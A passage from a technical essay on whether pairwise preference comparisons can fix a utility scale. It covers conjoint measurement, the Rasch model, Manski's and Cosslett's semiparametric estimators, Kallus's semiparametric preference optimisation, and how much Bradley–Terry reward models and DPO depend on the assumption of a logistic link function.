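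Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the two forms are no longer equivalent if the numbers must also predict choices between gambles. Suppose the person can choose either $44,000 with 10 days for certain or a coin toss between $40,000 with 10 days and $44,000 with 14. Under the additive rule, the certain job is worth 1 and the gamble averages 1, so a person who maximises expected utility is indifferent. Under the product rule, the certain job is worth 2 and the gamble averages 2.5. A preference for the gamble would count against using the sum as the utility. Choices like this would settle which numbers to use for gambles, but the trade-offs would no longer fix the scale by themselves.

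### Six jobs and five rods

The uniqueness theorem needs attributes with many levels. With a finite list of options, each comparison gives only an inequality. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a case with three levels of one attribute and two of the other, such as three salaries and two lengths of holiday. A person ranks the six jobs, from best to worst: high salary and long holiday, middle and long, high and short, low and long, middle and short, low and short. Salary values of 3, 1 and 0 (high, middle, low) and holiday values of 3 and 0.5 (long, short) fit this ranking. So do salary values of 3, 2 and 0 with the same holiday values. Moving from low to middle pay is worth half as much as moving from middle to high pay in the first solution, and twice as much in the second.

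If the values of the holidays can change too, the value of the middle salary can lie anywhere between those of the other two, so we can learn nothing from the ranking about the relative sizes of the steps. Length is no easier to measure under these conditions. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe five rods, with no copies and only a few combinations to compare. Two sets of lengths fit every observation but give different results for a combination nobody has tried.

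Analysts can use linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to check whether any values fit a set of comparisons and, if so, to explore their range. A standard sequence would narrow that range much faster, but Bouyssou and Pirlot report that decision analysts seldom build one. A standard sequence requires the person to be exactly indifferent between imaginary options, and errors accumulate. If the person in the example had said 14 days when 15 was correct, every later level would be wrong too.

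A small table is also a weak test of additivity. A person who prefers more pay and more holiday can rank nine jobs without ties in 42 ways, and only six of those rankings violate double cancellation. Someone who picked one of the 42 at random would pass six times in seven.

### The dispute over the Rasch model

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a statistical model can achieve conjoint measurement with noisy data. In the Rasch model, which they use to analyse tests, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with people competing against questions. If the model is true, ranking person–question pairs by the probability of a correct answer ranks them by a sum of two parts, one for the person and one for the question. *Fundamental Measurement*, an article on a website devoted to the model, quotes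 Brogden's 1977 conclusion that a model that fits therefore puts people and questions on an interval scale with a common unit.

Andrew Kyngdon objected that the Rasch model does not map a genuine system of observed relations into numbers. In reply, *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting the model does not automatically achieve conjoint measurement, but maintains that it could in principle.

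The concession matters because nobody observes the probabilities. A person usually answers each question once, just as raters usually compare two responses once. Probabilities calculated from a fitted Rasch model always satisfy the cancellation conditions, even if a different process produced the data, and so do win rates calculated from a reward model's scores. A real test has to use observed proportions, for example from groups of people with similar ability.

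Kyngdon ran such a check on answers to reading questions whose difficulty had already been rated on the Lexile scale, a commercial measure of reading. According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, the cancellation conditions held only when Kyngdon rearranged the data in a way that contradicted the Lexile difficulties. This is evidence against the Lexile scale, but it doesn't show whether other tests would pass.

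### Rewards that add up over time

Reinforcement learning supplies options whose parts add by definition. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. A rater who compares returns without error reveals only an order, but it can be an order of sums, and these allow one reward to serve as the measuring rod for another.

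Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can repeat either of two steps, one with a large reward x and one with a small positive reward y. The rater prefers two small rewards to one large one, so 1.9y is more than x. The rater also prefers two large rewards to three small ones, so 1.9x is more than 2.71y, and five small rewards to three large ones, so 4.10y is more than 2.71x. These three answers, with no noise and no gambles, show that x is between 1.43 and 1.51 times y.

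How precisely trade-offs fix the scale depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues found that error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the rewards up to a choice of unit in some environments, but only their order and signs in others. The worst case occurs, for example, when every episode ends after a single rewarded step, because there are then no rewards to trade off against each other.

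Comparisons of complete trajectories leave more of the reward function undetermined. We could add a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. If every starting state has the same bonus, this changes every return by the same constant, so the rater's answers stay the same. Like choosing separate zeros for f and g, this shifts value between the parts without affecting any comparison. Skalse and colleagues show that this freedom always exists, but they don't establish exactly what else such comparisons fail to determine.

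A language model's response with a single score provides no trade-offs, like an episode with one rewarded step. To obtain trade-offs, a developer could ask raters to choose between pairs of answers, with each pair containing one answer to each of two prompts. A rater might accept a slightly worse answer about the colour of the sky in exchange for a better answer to a medical question. If raters' choices between such pairs satisfied the cancellation conditions, and the answers varied finely enough in quality, the choices would fix a common unit for scoring answers to both prompts, which separate rankings for each prompt do not provide.

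## The case that the noise distribution need not be known

Those who hold the fifth position keep the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that choices depend on the utility gap, but drop its logistic curve. Debreu, like Davidson and Marschak, had already left the curve unspecified, but their constructions require exact choice frequencies and an almost unlimited supply of options. Econometricians usually have neither. They observe one choice from each of many people, know some attributes of the options, and want estimates that don't depend on a guess about the noise distribution.

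### Counting correct predictions

Suppose that an answer's utility is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its clarity. The utility gap between two answers is then

w₁ × (difference in accuracy) + w₂ × (difference in clarity),

and a rater chooses the first answer when the gap plus some random noise is positive. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, introduced a way to estimate such weights that assumes only that the noise has a median of zero for every pair. The noise is then as likely to help one answer as the other, so a majority prefers the first answer exactly when the gap is positive. The noise can be ten times as large for one pair as for another, and its distribution can have a different shape each time.

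To find the weights, an analyst predicts every choice with many different sets of weights and keeps the set with the most correct predictions. In *The ET Interview*, Manski recalls arriving at this "maximum score" criterion while trying to understand why maximum likelihood, the standard method, works. The 1975 article partly proved that the estimates approach the true weights as data accumulate, and *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) completed the proof. *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) extends the method to people who rank several options, and still allows some people's choices to be noisier than others'.

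Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, tested the method on simulated choices. In one of their designs, the noise grows faster than the utility gap. People choose the better option about 90 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, but only about 61 per cent of the time when it is 4. Most choices still favour the better option in both cases, but inferring the gaps from these frequencies would put them in the wrong order. When they fitted a logistic curve to choices with uneven noise, the estimates were biased, and the size of the bias varied substantially with the form of the noise. Larger samples would not have helped, because the biases were already close to those that unlimited data would produce.

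Majority verdicts on trade-offs determine the ratio of the weights. Suppose most raters will give up any amount of clarity below two points to gain one point of accuracy, but no amount above two. Accuracy then has twice the weight of clarity. As in conjoint measurement, the interval scale depends on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. The majority verdicts would be the same if the true utility were the cube of that sum.

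Comparisons determine the ratio of the weights exactly only if the attributes vary enough. Manski and Thompson give a sufficient condition: no attribute is a fixed combination of the others, and at least one varies continuously over an unlimited range. Many attributes take only a few values, a problem Manski addressed in his 1988 work on identification. Suppose raters score accuracy and clarity as 0, 1 or 2, and accuracy has 1.6 times the weight of clarity. Majorities will favour one more point of accuracy over one more point of clarity, but not over two more points, so the comparisons establish only that the ratio lies between 1 and 2.

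Recovering the weights of a linear utility function also depends on who chooses the pairs. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove that, for many ways of drawing pairs at random, no method can recover the weights from a reasonable number of comparisons without strong modelling assumptions, even if raters never err. If the analyst can choose the pairs, the weights can be recovered with or without noise.

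Even ideal data can't determine the unit, because multiplying the weights and the noise by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. An analyst who doesn't know the size of the noise must therefore set the unit by convention. Manski and Thompson make the squares of the weights add up to 1, and Ge and colleagues make the weights add up to 1.

### One unknown curve for every pair

Maximum score uses only the winner of each comparison, so it ignores the difference between 88 votes and 73. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, made use of that difference by assuming more about the noise. The choice probability is

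P = F(V),

where V is the utility gap, calculated from the attributes with unknown weights, and F is the distribution function of the noise. F can have any shape, but it must be the same for every pair. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the attributes affect the probability only through the single number V. Cosslett proved that the data can determine both the weights and F.

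For example, suppose 88 in 100 raters prefer an answer that is one point more accurate than its rival and equally clear, and 73 in 100 prefer one that is one point clearer and equally accurate. Equal weights would give both pairs the same gap, so no curve relating gaps to probabilities could fit both results. A weight of 3 on accuracy and 1 on clarity could fit them. But if 88 in 100 also prefer an answer that is two points clearer and equally accurate, those weights fail. They give this pair a gap of 2 and the first pair a gap of 3, and a rising curve cannot give both gaps the same probability. A weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity fits all three results.

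Cosslett's method estimates such weights by maximum likelihood. For each trial set of weights, the analyst computes the gap for every pair, finds the increasing curve that best fits the choices, and records how well that curve predicts them. The estimate is the set of weights whose curve predicts the choices best.

The frequencies also help when attributes take only a few values. In the example with the ratio of 1.6, gaining a point of accuracy while losing a point of clarity is worth 0.6 points of clarity. Gaining two points of clarity while losing a point of accuracy is worth 0.4. The first change wins more often, which rules out ratios below 1.5 and leaves a range of 1.5 to 2.

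In *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators of the Binary Choice and the Censored Regression Models*, Cosslett (1987) calculated how precise an estimator can be in large samples if it assumes no particular noise distribution. Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, constructed an estimator that reaches this limit. Their simulations suggest that it may be only modestly less precise than maximum likelihood with a known distribution. Klein and Spady also report good results in small samples. However, Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025), in *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, write that researchers have found the estimator very difficult to implement and poor in small samples. They propose a simpler version.

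With the shared curve, estimates of the weights can also improve faster as the sample grows. *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models* (Ichimura, 1991) describes an estimator of the weights, up to a multiplicative constant, whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many choices. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that the error of maximum score shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many.

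### When the utility function is free as well

A weighted sum has only a few unknown numbers, whereas a reward model is a neural network that can represent almost any utility function. Suppose raters judge one answer at a time and accept it with probability F(h), where h is its utility. If the utilities of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 3 and F is logistic, raters accept the answers 50, 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Now let g be any strictly increasing function. If we replace h with g(h), and replace F with a curve that undoes g before applying F, the predictions stay the same:

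F(g⁻¹(g(h))) = F(h).

For example, the squares 0, 4 and 9 fit the acceptance rates if the new curve takes the square root first. When both h and F are free, acceptance rates determine only an order, no matter how many answers raters judge.

Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing and the Binary Choice Models*, proved that both functions can nevertheless be identified without assuming a formula for either, by restricting the general shape of h with properties such as monotonicity, concavity and homogeneity of degree one. Homogeneity of degree one means that multiplying every attribute by a positive number multiplies the utility by the same number. If h and g(h) both have this property, then multiplying any utility by a positive number must multiply the output of g by that number too, so g can only multiply utilities by a constant.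 Homogeneity makes sense for some economic quantities, but it is hard to say what doubling every attribute of a written answer would mean.

When two answers are compared, the link function is applied to the difference between their utilities. The gap between C and A is the gap between B and A plus the gap between C and B, and any transformation of the gaps must preserve this sum. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses this restriction so that it needs neither a formula for the reward nor a known link.

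### A policy as an index

Kallus starts from the policy that a developer wants. It has the highest average reward among all policies that stay within a fixed budget of divergence from the reference policy. Kallus allows several measures of divergence, but the formulas are simplest for the KL divergence, on which the KL penalty is based. As long as the budget is too small for the policy to choose the best response every time, the best policy π* has the form

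π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a positive number that depends on the budget. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × h(x, y) + λ(x), with h(x, y) = log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The term λ(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and the reward gap is β times the difference in h. For example, suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives answers A, B and C a probability of one third each, and their rewards are 0, 2 and 3. The best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.035, 0.26 and 0.71. Their values of h are about −2.25, −0.25 and 0.75, so the gaps are 2 and 1, the same as the gaps between the rewards.

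Kallus assumes that an unknown link function turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. Because the link can be any increasing curve, it can absorb the factor β. The choice probability is then an unknown function of the difference in h, which makes this a single-index model whose index comes from a policy. Kallus's developer tries out policies in the same way that Cosslett's analyst tries out weights. DPO uses the same index but assumes a logistic link, which can lead to the wrong policy if the true link is different.

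The argument requires that the developer can train π*. Otherwise, the true reward gaps may not match the index of any available policy.

The developer does not need the exact rewards, because multiplying them all by one positive number and adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the best policy unchanged once the developer adjusts β to use the same budget. Kallus also proves that an index close to the true one, up to these changes, produces a policy close to the best one.

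### Why the gaps must be proportional

Suppose two sets of utilities, u and v, explain the same choices, each with its own link function. If both links keep rising, any two pairs with the same gap in v have the same choice probability, and therefore the same gap in u. A larger gap in v also means a larger gap in u. So there is an increasing function m, the same for all pairs, for which

u(a) − u(b) = m(v(a) − v(b)).

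Now take three responses a, b and c to one prompt. Let p be the gap v(a) − v(b) and q the gap v(b) − v(c), so that v(a) − v(c) is p + q. The gaps in u add up in the same way:

m(p + q) = u(a) − u(c) = [u(a) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(c)] = m(p) + m(q).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting q equal to p gives m(2p) = 2m(p), and adding p repeatedly gives m(np) = n × m(p) for any whole number n, so m(p/n) = m(p)/n. If m(1) is k, then m(t) = kt for every fraction t. Since m is increasing, its value at any other number must lie between its values at the fractions on either side, and we can choose those fractions as close together as we like. Therefore m(t) = kt everywhere.

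This is the core of Kallus's Theorem 3. The two sets of utilities are related by

u(x, y) = k × v(x, y) + b(x),

with a separate shift b(x) for each prompt and one multiplier k for all prompts. These are the changes that leave the best policy the same. The single multiplier also provides the common unit across prompts that rankings of responses lack.

The three answers about the sky show why all prompts share the same multiplier. Without a known link, we can conclude from the 88 votes for B over A and the 73 for C over B only that the first improvement is larger. Suppose another prompt has answers D, E and F, and that of 100 raters, 73 prefer E to D, 73 prefer F to E, and 88 prefer F to D. The gap that produces 88 votes must then be twice the gap that produces 73. If the same link applies to both prompts, the improvement from A to B is twice the improvement from B to C, and we have not assumed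 a logistic curve. This is the same reasoning as in the earlier midpoint construction, except that the midpoint belongs to a different prompt.

### What the proof requires

With only two responses to each prompt, there is no chain of gaps to add up. We can conclude only that m(−t) = −m(t), because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap. Cubing every gap, so that gaps of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts became 1, 8 and 27, would then fit the choices equally well. From the choice frequencies, we could infer the order of the gaps but not their sizes, unless other data, such as response times, provided the missing information.

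Each prompt must have at least three possible responses, but the dataset need not contain three for every prompt. The theorem describes what unlimited data would determine if raters could be shown any pair of responses that the reference policy might produce. When the dataset has only the usual single pair per prompt, the network has to infer the other comparisons in the chain by generalising across prompts, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will do so accurately.

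The gaps must also vary enough. Kallus's proof uses chains in which a gap of any size within the range can be followed by any sufficiently small gap. Suppose instead that half the prompts have responses with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the other half have responses with utilities 0, 3 and 6. If we multiply the utilities on the second half by ten, the gaps of 3 and 6 become 30 and 60, which are still larger than 1 and 2. Some link function therefore still fits, even though the two halves have been scaled differently. This can't happen if the gaps vary gradually, because small gaps then add up to large ones. Gradual variation also helps when the link flattens out. If people choose the better response 99 per cent of the time whenever the gap exceeds 5, we need comparisons with intermediate responses to distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 60.

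The most demanding requirement is that all prompts share a single link. If each prompt had its own link, enough variation among its responses would still fix their utilities up to a positive affine transformation, but each prompt would have a separate multiplier, so the prompts would again have no common unit.

If the noise can also differ from pair to pair and we know only that its median is zero, we can identify even less. Kallus points out that any index with the right signs then fits the choices. So if the reward can take any form, Manski's assumption generally determines only which of two responses is better, though it is enough to determine the weights when the reward is a weighted sum.

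Leaving the link function unspecified does not help if choices depend on differences in something other than utility. If raters followed the linear scores that Zhao and colleagues considered, Kallus's method would recover the logarithm of utility. It would then train a policy to maximise the average of that logarithm, not the average utility the developer wanted, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the comparisons.

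### Fitting the policy

Kallus proposes three training methods. Profiled semiparametric preference optimisation (PSPO) is the closest to Cosslett's method. The developer fits the best increasing curve for the current policy, adjusts the policy to suit that curve, and repeats. Kallus proves that PSPO finds the right policy given enough data, but does not prove how quickly it does so.

Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by averaging raters' choices over pairs with similar index values. Its training objective limits the effect of errors in this estimate, so halving the error reduces its effect on the policy's guaranteed accuracy to about a quarter. The objective cannot distinguish an index from its negative, which would favour the worst responses, so Kallus checks afterwards which sign agrees with the raters' choices.

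Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares the gaps of different pairs instead of estimating a curve. If the index is right, pairs in which the second response won should tend to have larger gaps in its favour than pairs in which it lost. RSPO looks for the policy that most often produces this order. These comparisons use information about the gaps' relative sizes, whereas maximum score checks only whether each gap is above or below zero. RSPO's theoretical guarantee can be much weaker than OSPO's. In an example with a very flexible class of policies, halving the bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO.

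Kallus compared these methods with DPO on simulated choices. Each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers and had ten possible responses, and a small neural network determined the true rewards. The link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. When s is 0, the link is logistic and the better response wins 98 per cent of the time at a gap of 1. When s is 1.5, it wins only 56 per cent at a gap of 1 but 94 per cent at a gap of 2. Each method learned from 1,000 comparisons. Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times for values of s from 0 to 1.5 and measured the average reward at a KL budget of 0.2.

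All four methods did well when the link was logistic. As s increased, DPO's reward fell. RSPO still did well with small departures from the logistic curve but got worse with larger ones, because in practice it uses a logistic loss. PSPO performed less well overall but lost little as s grew, and OSPO had the highest reward throughout. The simulation was favourable to the theory, since one link generated all the choices and the trained policies had the same architecture as the network behind the rewards.

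A second experiment used the language model Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model produced two responses to each prompt, a larger reward model scored them, and a mixture of two logistic curves converted the score gap into a simulated choice. Kallus concludes from the experiments that the methods are robust to how feedback relates to reward. But in both experiments the same curve generated every choice, so neither tested the methods on noise that differs between prompts or raters. The language-model test was also small, with 25 policy updates in the main runs and an evaluation on 64 prompts from the same set. To keep training stable, Kallus mixed a 5 per cent share of a logistic curve into the links that PSPO and OSPO estimated, so these versions still relied partly on the logistic assumption.

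## How much the fitted numbers depend on the link function

Kallus estimates the link function from the data, but the standard recipe for reward models assumes that it is logistic. To see what rides on that assumption, suppose raters prefer the better answer 75 per cent of the time in one pair and 99 per cent of the time in another. If F is the link function, the second utility gap divided by the first is

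F⁻¹(0.99) / F⁻¹(0.75),

where F⁻¹ turns a choice probability back into a gap. Under the logistic link, the gaps are the log-odds, 4.60 and 1.10, so the second is 4.2 times the first. The table compares this with three other links. The linear link adds the same amount of probability for each unit of gap until it reaches 100 per cent, and the normal link is Thurstone's. The Cauchy link assumes that very large fluctuations are fairly common, so it takes an enormous gap to make raters nearly unanimous.

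| Link | Gap at 99% ÷ gap at 75% | P(a,c) if P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.0 | 100% |
| Normal | 3.4 | 91.1% |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 90.0% |
| Cauchy | 32 | 85.2% |

The choice of link matters mostly for lopsided votes. For frequencies of 60 and 75 per cent, all four links give a ratio between 2.5 and 3.1. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for such models, calls the estimates from the logistic and normal links nearly identical. This is fair for closely matched options, but if the 75 per cent is raised to 99, the ratios from those two links differ by about a fifth.

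### Chains of options

A chain of three options can show which link is right, but two unconnected pairs cannot, because every link can assign gaps that fit them. If raters choose a over b 75 per cent of the time, and b over c just as often, the gap between a and c is twice the gap between a and b. Each link then predicts how often raters will choose a over c, as the last column of the table shows. The linear link predicts that they always will, so a single vote for c over a would refute it. The normal and logistic predictions are only 1.1 percentage points apart.

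Detecting a difference that small takes many votes. Suppose the normal link is true and we want an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the logistic link at the 5 per cent significance level. If we knew the two 75 per cent figures exactly, we would need about 5,300 votes between a and c. Since we must estimate those figures too, we need about 10,600 votes on each of the three pairs, or about 32,000 in all. If the Cauchy link were true instead, about 650 votes per pair would be enough.

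The test needs fewer votes when the steps are wider. With steps of 90 per cent, the logistic link predicts 98.8 per cent for the long comparison and the normal link predicts 99.5, and about 2,100 votes per pair would separate them. But random clicks on about 2 per cent of comparisons would cancel the difference. Reward datasets rarely allow the test at either step size, since they usually have one label per pair and often no third response to complete the chain.

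Chatbot leaderboards have far more votes per pair. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a test that fits utilities to half of the votes and checks the predicted frequencies against the other half, which must include at least two votes for each pair. The paper applies the test to the LMSYS leaderboard, on which people choose between answers from two language models. For small groups of frequently compared language models, the misfit exceeded the test's threshold in only about 10 per cent of random splits, whether the link was logistic or normal. With 21 language models, it exceeded the threshold in about 60 per cent. Switching from the logistic link to the normal one would not fix this, because both fail. Part of the problem may be the order of presentation, since the data distinguish the answer shown first from the one shown second, and neither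 the logistic nor the normal model allows for an advantage from position.

A failed chain can also mean that no utilities exist. Under any link, the gaps around a triple must cancel:

F⁻¹(P(a,b)) + F⁻¹(P(b,c)) + F⁻¹(P(c,a)) = 0.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which a pool of raters prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each by two votes to one. The three log-odds add up to about 2.1, but utility gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. Changing the link cannot fix this, because every link makes all three gaps positive. Pooling votes from raters with different utilities can produce such a cycle even if each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model.

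*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the chain test into a measure for language models that act as judges. It compares the judge's win rate for one pair with the rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two pairs. The win rates come from the judge's token probabilities, so repeated votes are unnecessary. However, passing shows only that the judge's probabilities are consistent with the logistic curve, and human choice frequencies might follow a different curve.

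### Unanimous choices

When every rater chooses the same answer, the logistic link implies an infinite reward gap between the two answers. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then never gives the losing answer, however large the KL penalty. The same thing happens when raters agree only because the sample is small. If raters choose one answer 80 per cent of the time, three votes will all agree about half the time, and a single vote is always unanimous.

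In practice, training stops at a finite gap, but the data don't determine where. Suppose we fit a gap g to a single vote and add a penalty of (λ/2)g² to keep it small. The best fit satisfies

λg = 1 / (1 + exp(g)).

The fitted gap g is 1.6 when the penalty λ is 0.1, 3.4 when λ is 0.01, and 5.2 when λ is 0.001. Without a penalty, the gap depends on when training stops. Under plain gradient descent, each step widens the gap in proportion to the remaining probability of error, which is about exp(−g), so the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap.

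Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is why reward models have an advantage over DPO. Developers regularise reward models, which makes them underfit the data. The rewards therefore stay moderate, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although stopping training early can have a similar effect. If this explanation is right, the size of a large reward gap depends partly on how the developer guarded against overfitting.

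Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises win rates instead of log-odds. In log-odds, raising a win rate from 99 to 99.7 per cent counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 75. Under IPO, the first improvement counts for very little. For two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, a 99 per cent win rate gives about twice the reward gap of a 75 per cent win rate, as in the linear row of the table. Using IPO is a decision about what to maximise, so it doesn't require the linear link to describe raters. If raters unanimously prefer one of the two responses and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the trained policy gives that response 62 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent under log-odds.

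The problem persisted after IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objected that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but does not keep the policy as a whole close to the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, still treat over-optimisation as a well-known weakness of DPO. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses on which the policies agree.

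### One label per pair

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that had 1.7 million votes on 130 models. A reward dataset with N responses typically has only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in one pair. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can work with fewer because it generalises from similar pairs. It computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response.

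Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the fitted rewards approach the true ones up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that the logistic link is correct, that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, and that extreme choice probabilities are rare. The last condition matters because an error in the probability P produces an error in the reward gap about 1/(P(1 − P)) times as large. An error of half a percentage point in P changes the gap by about 0.03 when P is 75 per cent, but by between 0.4 and 0.7 when P is 99 per cent.

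Such errors carry over to other pairs. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), a dataset implies that raters choose a over b 99 per cent of the time and b over c 2 per cent of the time. Two reward models reproduce the second figure but learn 99.99 and 98.01 per cent for the first. For a against c, which neither saw in training, one then predicts 99.5 per cent and the other 50. (The article gives the higher figure as 96, but the Bradley–Terry formula yields 99.5.)

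The embedding also determines which differences between responses can affect their scores. If it represents two responses identically, the model gives them the same score and predicts that each will be preferred 50 per cent of the time, whatever the raters think. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into the part due to such merging and the part that no set of scores could remove. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but can expose more cycles and so increase the second. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an embedding of intermediate size often had the lowest total loss. This can't be true in general of the best possible fit, because a model with a more detailed embedding could ignore the extra detail.

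### The closest wrong model

If the true link is not logistic, a Bradley–Terry fit still converges to something. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. For a pair with true probability P and predicted probability Q, the distance is the KL divergence,

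P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

The fit minimises the average of this distance, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some Bradley–Terry model matches every probability, the weights don't affect the scores. Otherwise, the scores depend on which pairs somebody chose to compare and how often.

Suppose a, b and c are equally spaced in utility and the true link is Cauchy, so the frequencies are 75, 75 and 85.2 per cent. With unlimited votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives these gaps:

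| Pairs compared | Gap between a and b | Gap between b and c | First gap ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b and b–c | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| a–b and a–c | 1.10 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| b–c and a–c | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.6 |
| All three, equally often | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

The first three rows fit their data perfectly because two gaps can always match two frequencies, so the fit can't reveal the error. The order is right in every row. If the true link were normal, the last column would range only from 0.9 to 1.1, so confusing those two links matters much less at these frequencies.

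To check the theorem on simulated data, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while leaving the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error of the scores relative to that model fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the data did follow the Bradley–Terry model. Scores that converge as data accumulate are therefore no evidence that the link function is right.

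Even a model that fits perfectly may not measure utility. Suppose a developer takes every winning response from one generator and every losing response from another, independently for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, and that a response's score is the natural logarithm of the first generator's probability of producing it divided by the second's. A response that the first generator is three times as likely to produce scores about 1.1, however good it is. They also warn that the model may fit badly if somebody wrote the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then not independent.

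In another experiment, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same comparisons. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, had an average score gap of 10.8. Read as log-odds, that gap implies that only one rater in nearly 50,000 would disagree. Yet the model ranked only 74 per cent of the test pairs correctly, so its gaps are not believable estimates of how often raters would agree.

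### Scores that need only be in order

Sun and colleagues argue that a developer who only wants to pick the best response doesn't need the logistic form, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same response. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds of winning as the score.

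They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of raters, with error rates from 5 to 38 per cent. Each newly trained model picked the best of 500 responses, and the reward model that had supplied its labels scored the picks. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors became more frequent, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

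The classifiers often did better than the Bradley–Terry model, even though that model had the right link. This is good evidence that the Bradley–Terry loss is unnecessary for choosing among responses. It is only weak evidence about the logistic link, because the simulated raters' errors followed a logistic curve.

In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Comparisons across prompts could connect the scores for separate prompts. But the simulated raters already scored all prompts on one scale, and people may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

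### The labels that would settle it

A direct test needs three responses to the same prompt, with many votes on all three pairs. These triples would also supply the chains that Kallus's theorem requires. The votes can be spread across many triples if the same link applies to all of them, so about a hundred triples with a hundred votes on each pair would provide the 32,000 votes needed to separate the normal and logistic links. Raters should see each pair in both orders, so that an advantage from position isn't mistaken for a fault in the link. If no link makes the gaps cancel, the assumption of a single utility scale or a shared link is wrong, and choosing a different curve won't fix it.

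Some triples should include a nearly unanimous pair, because the links' predictions differ most there. Suppose raters choose a over c 99 per cent of the time, and b is the stochastic midpoint. The predicted rate of choosing a over b is then 74.5 per cent under the linear link, 87.8 under the normal, 90.9 under the logistic and 98.0 under the Cauchy.

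## Whether choice noise is the same across pairs, raters and datasets

A test of the link function on triples of responses assumes that every vote has the same noise level. But some raters are more consistent than others, and some pairs are harder to judge. To allow for differences between raters, we can write the probability that rater k chooses a over b as

P_k(a,b) = F(beta_k × [u_k(a) − u_k(b)]),

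where u_k is the rater's own utility function and beta_k is the rater's sensitivity. Even if we know F exactly, the rater's choices determine only the product of the sensitivity and the utility gap.

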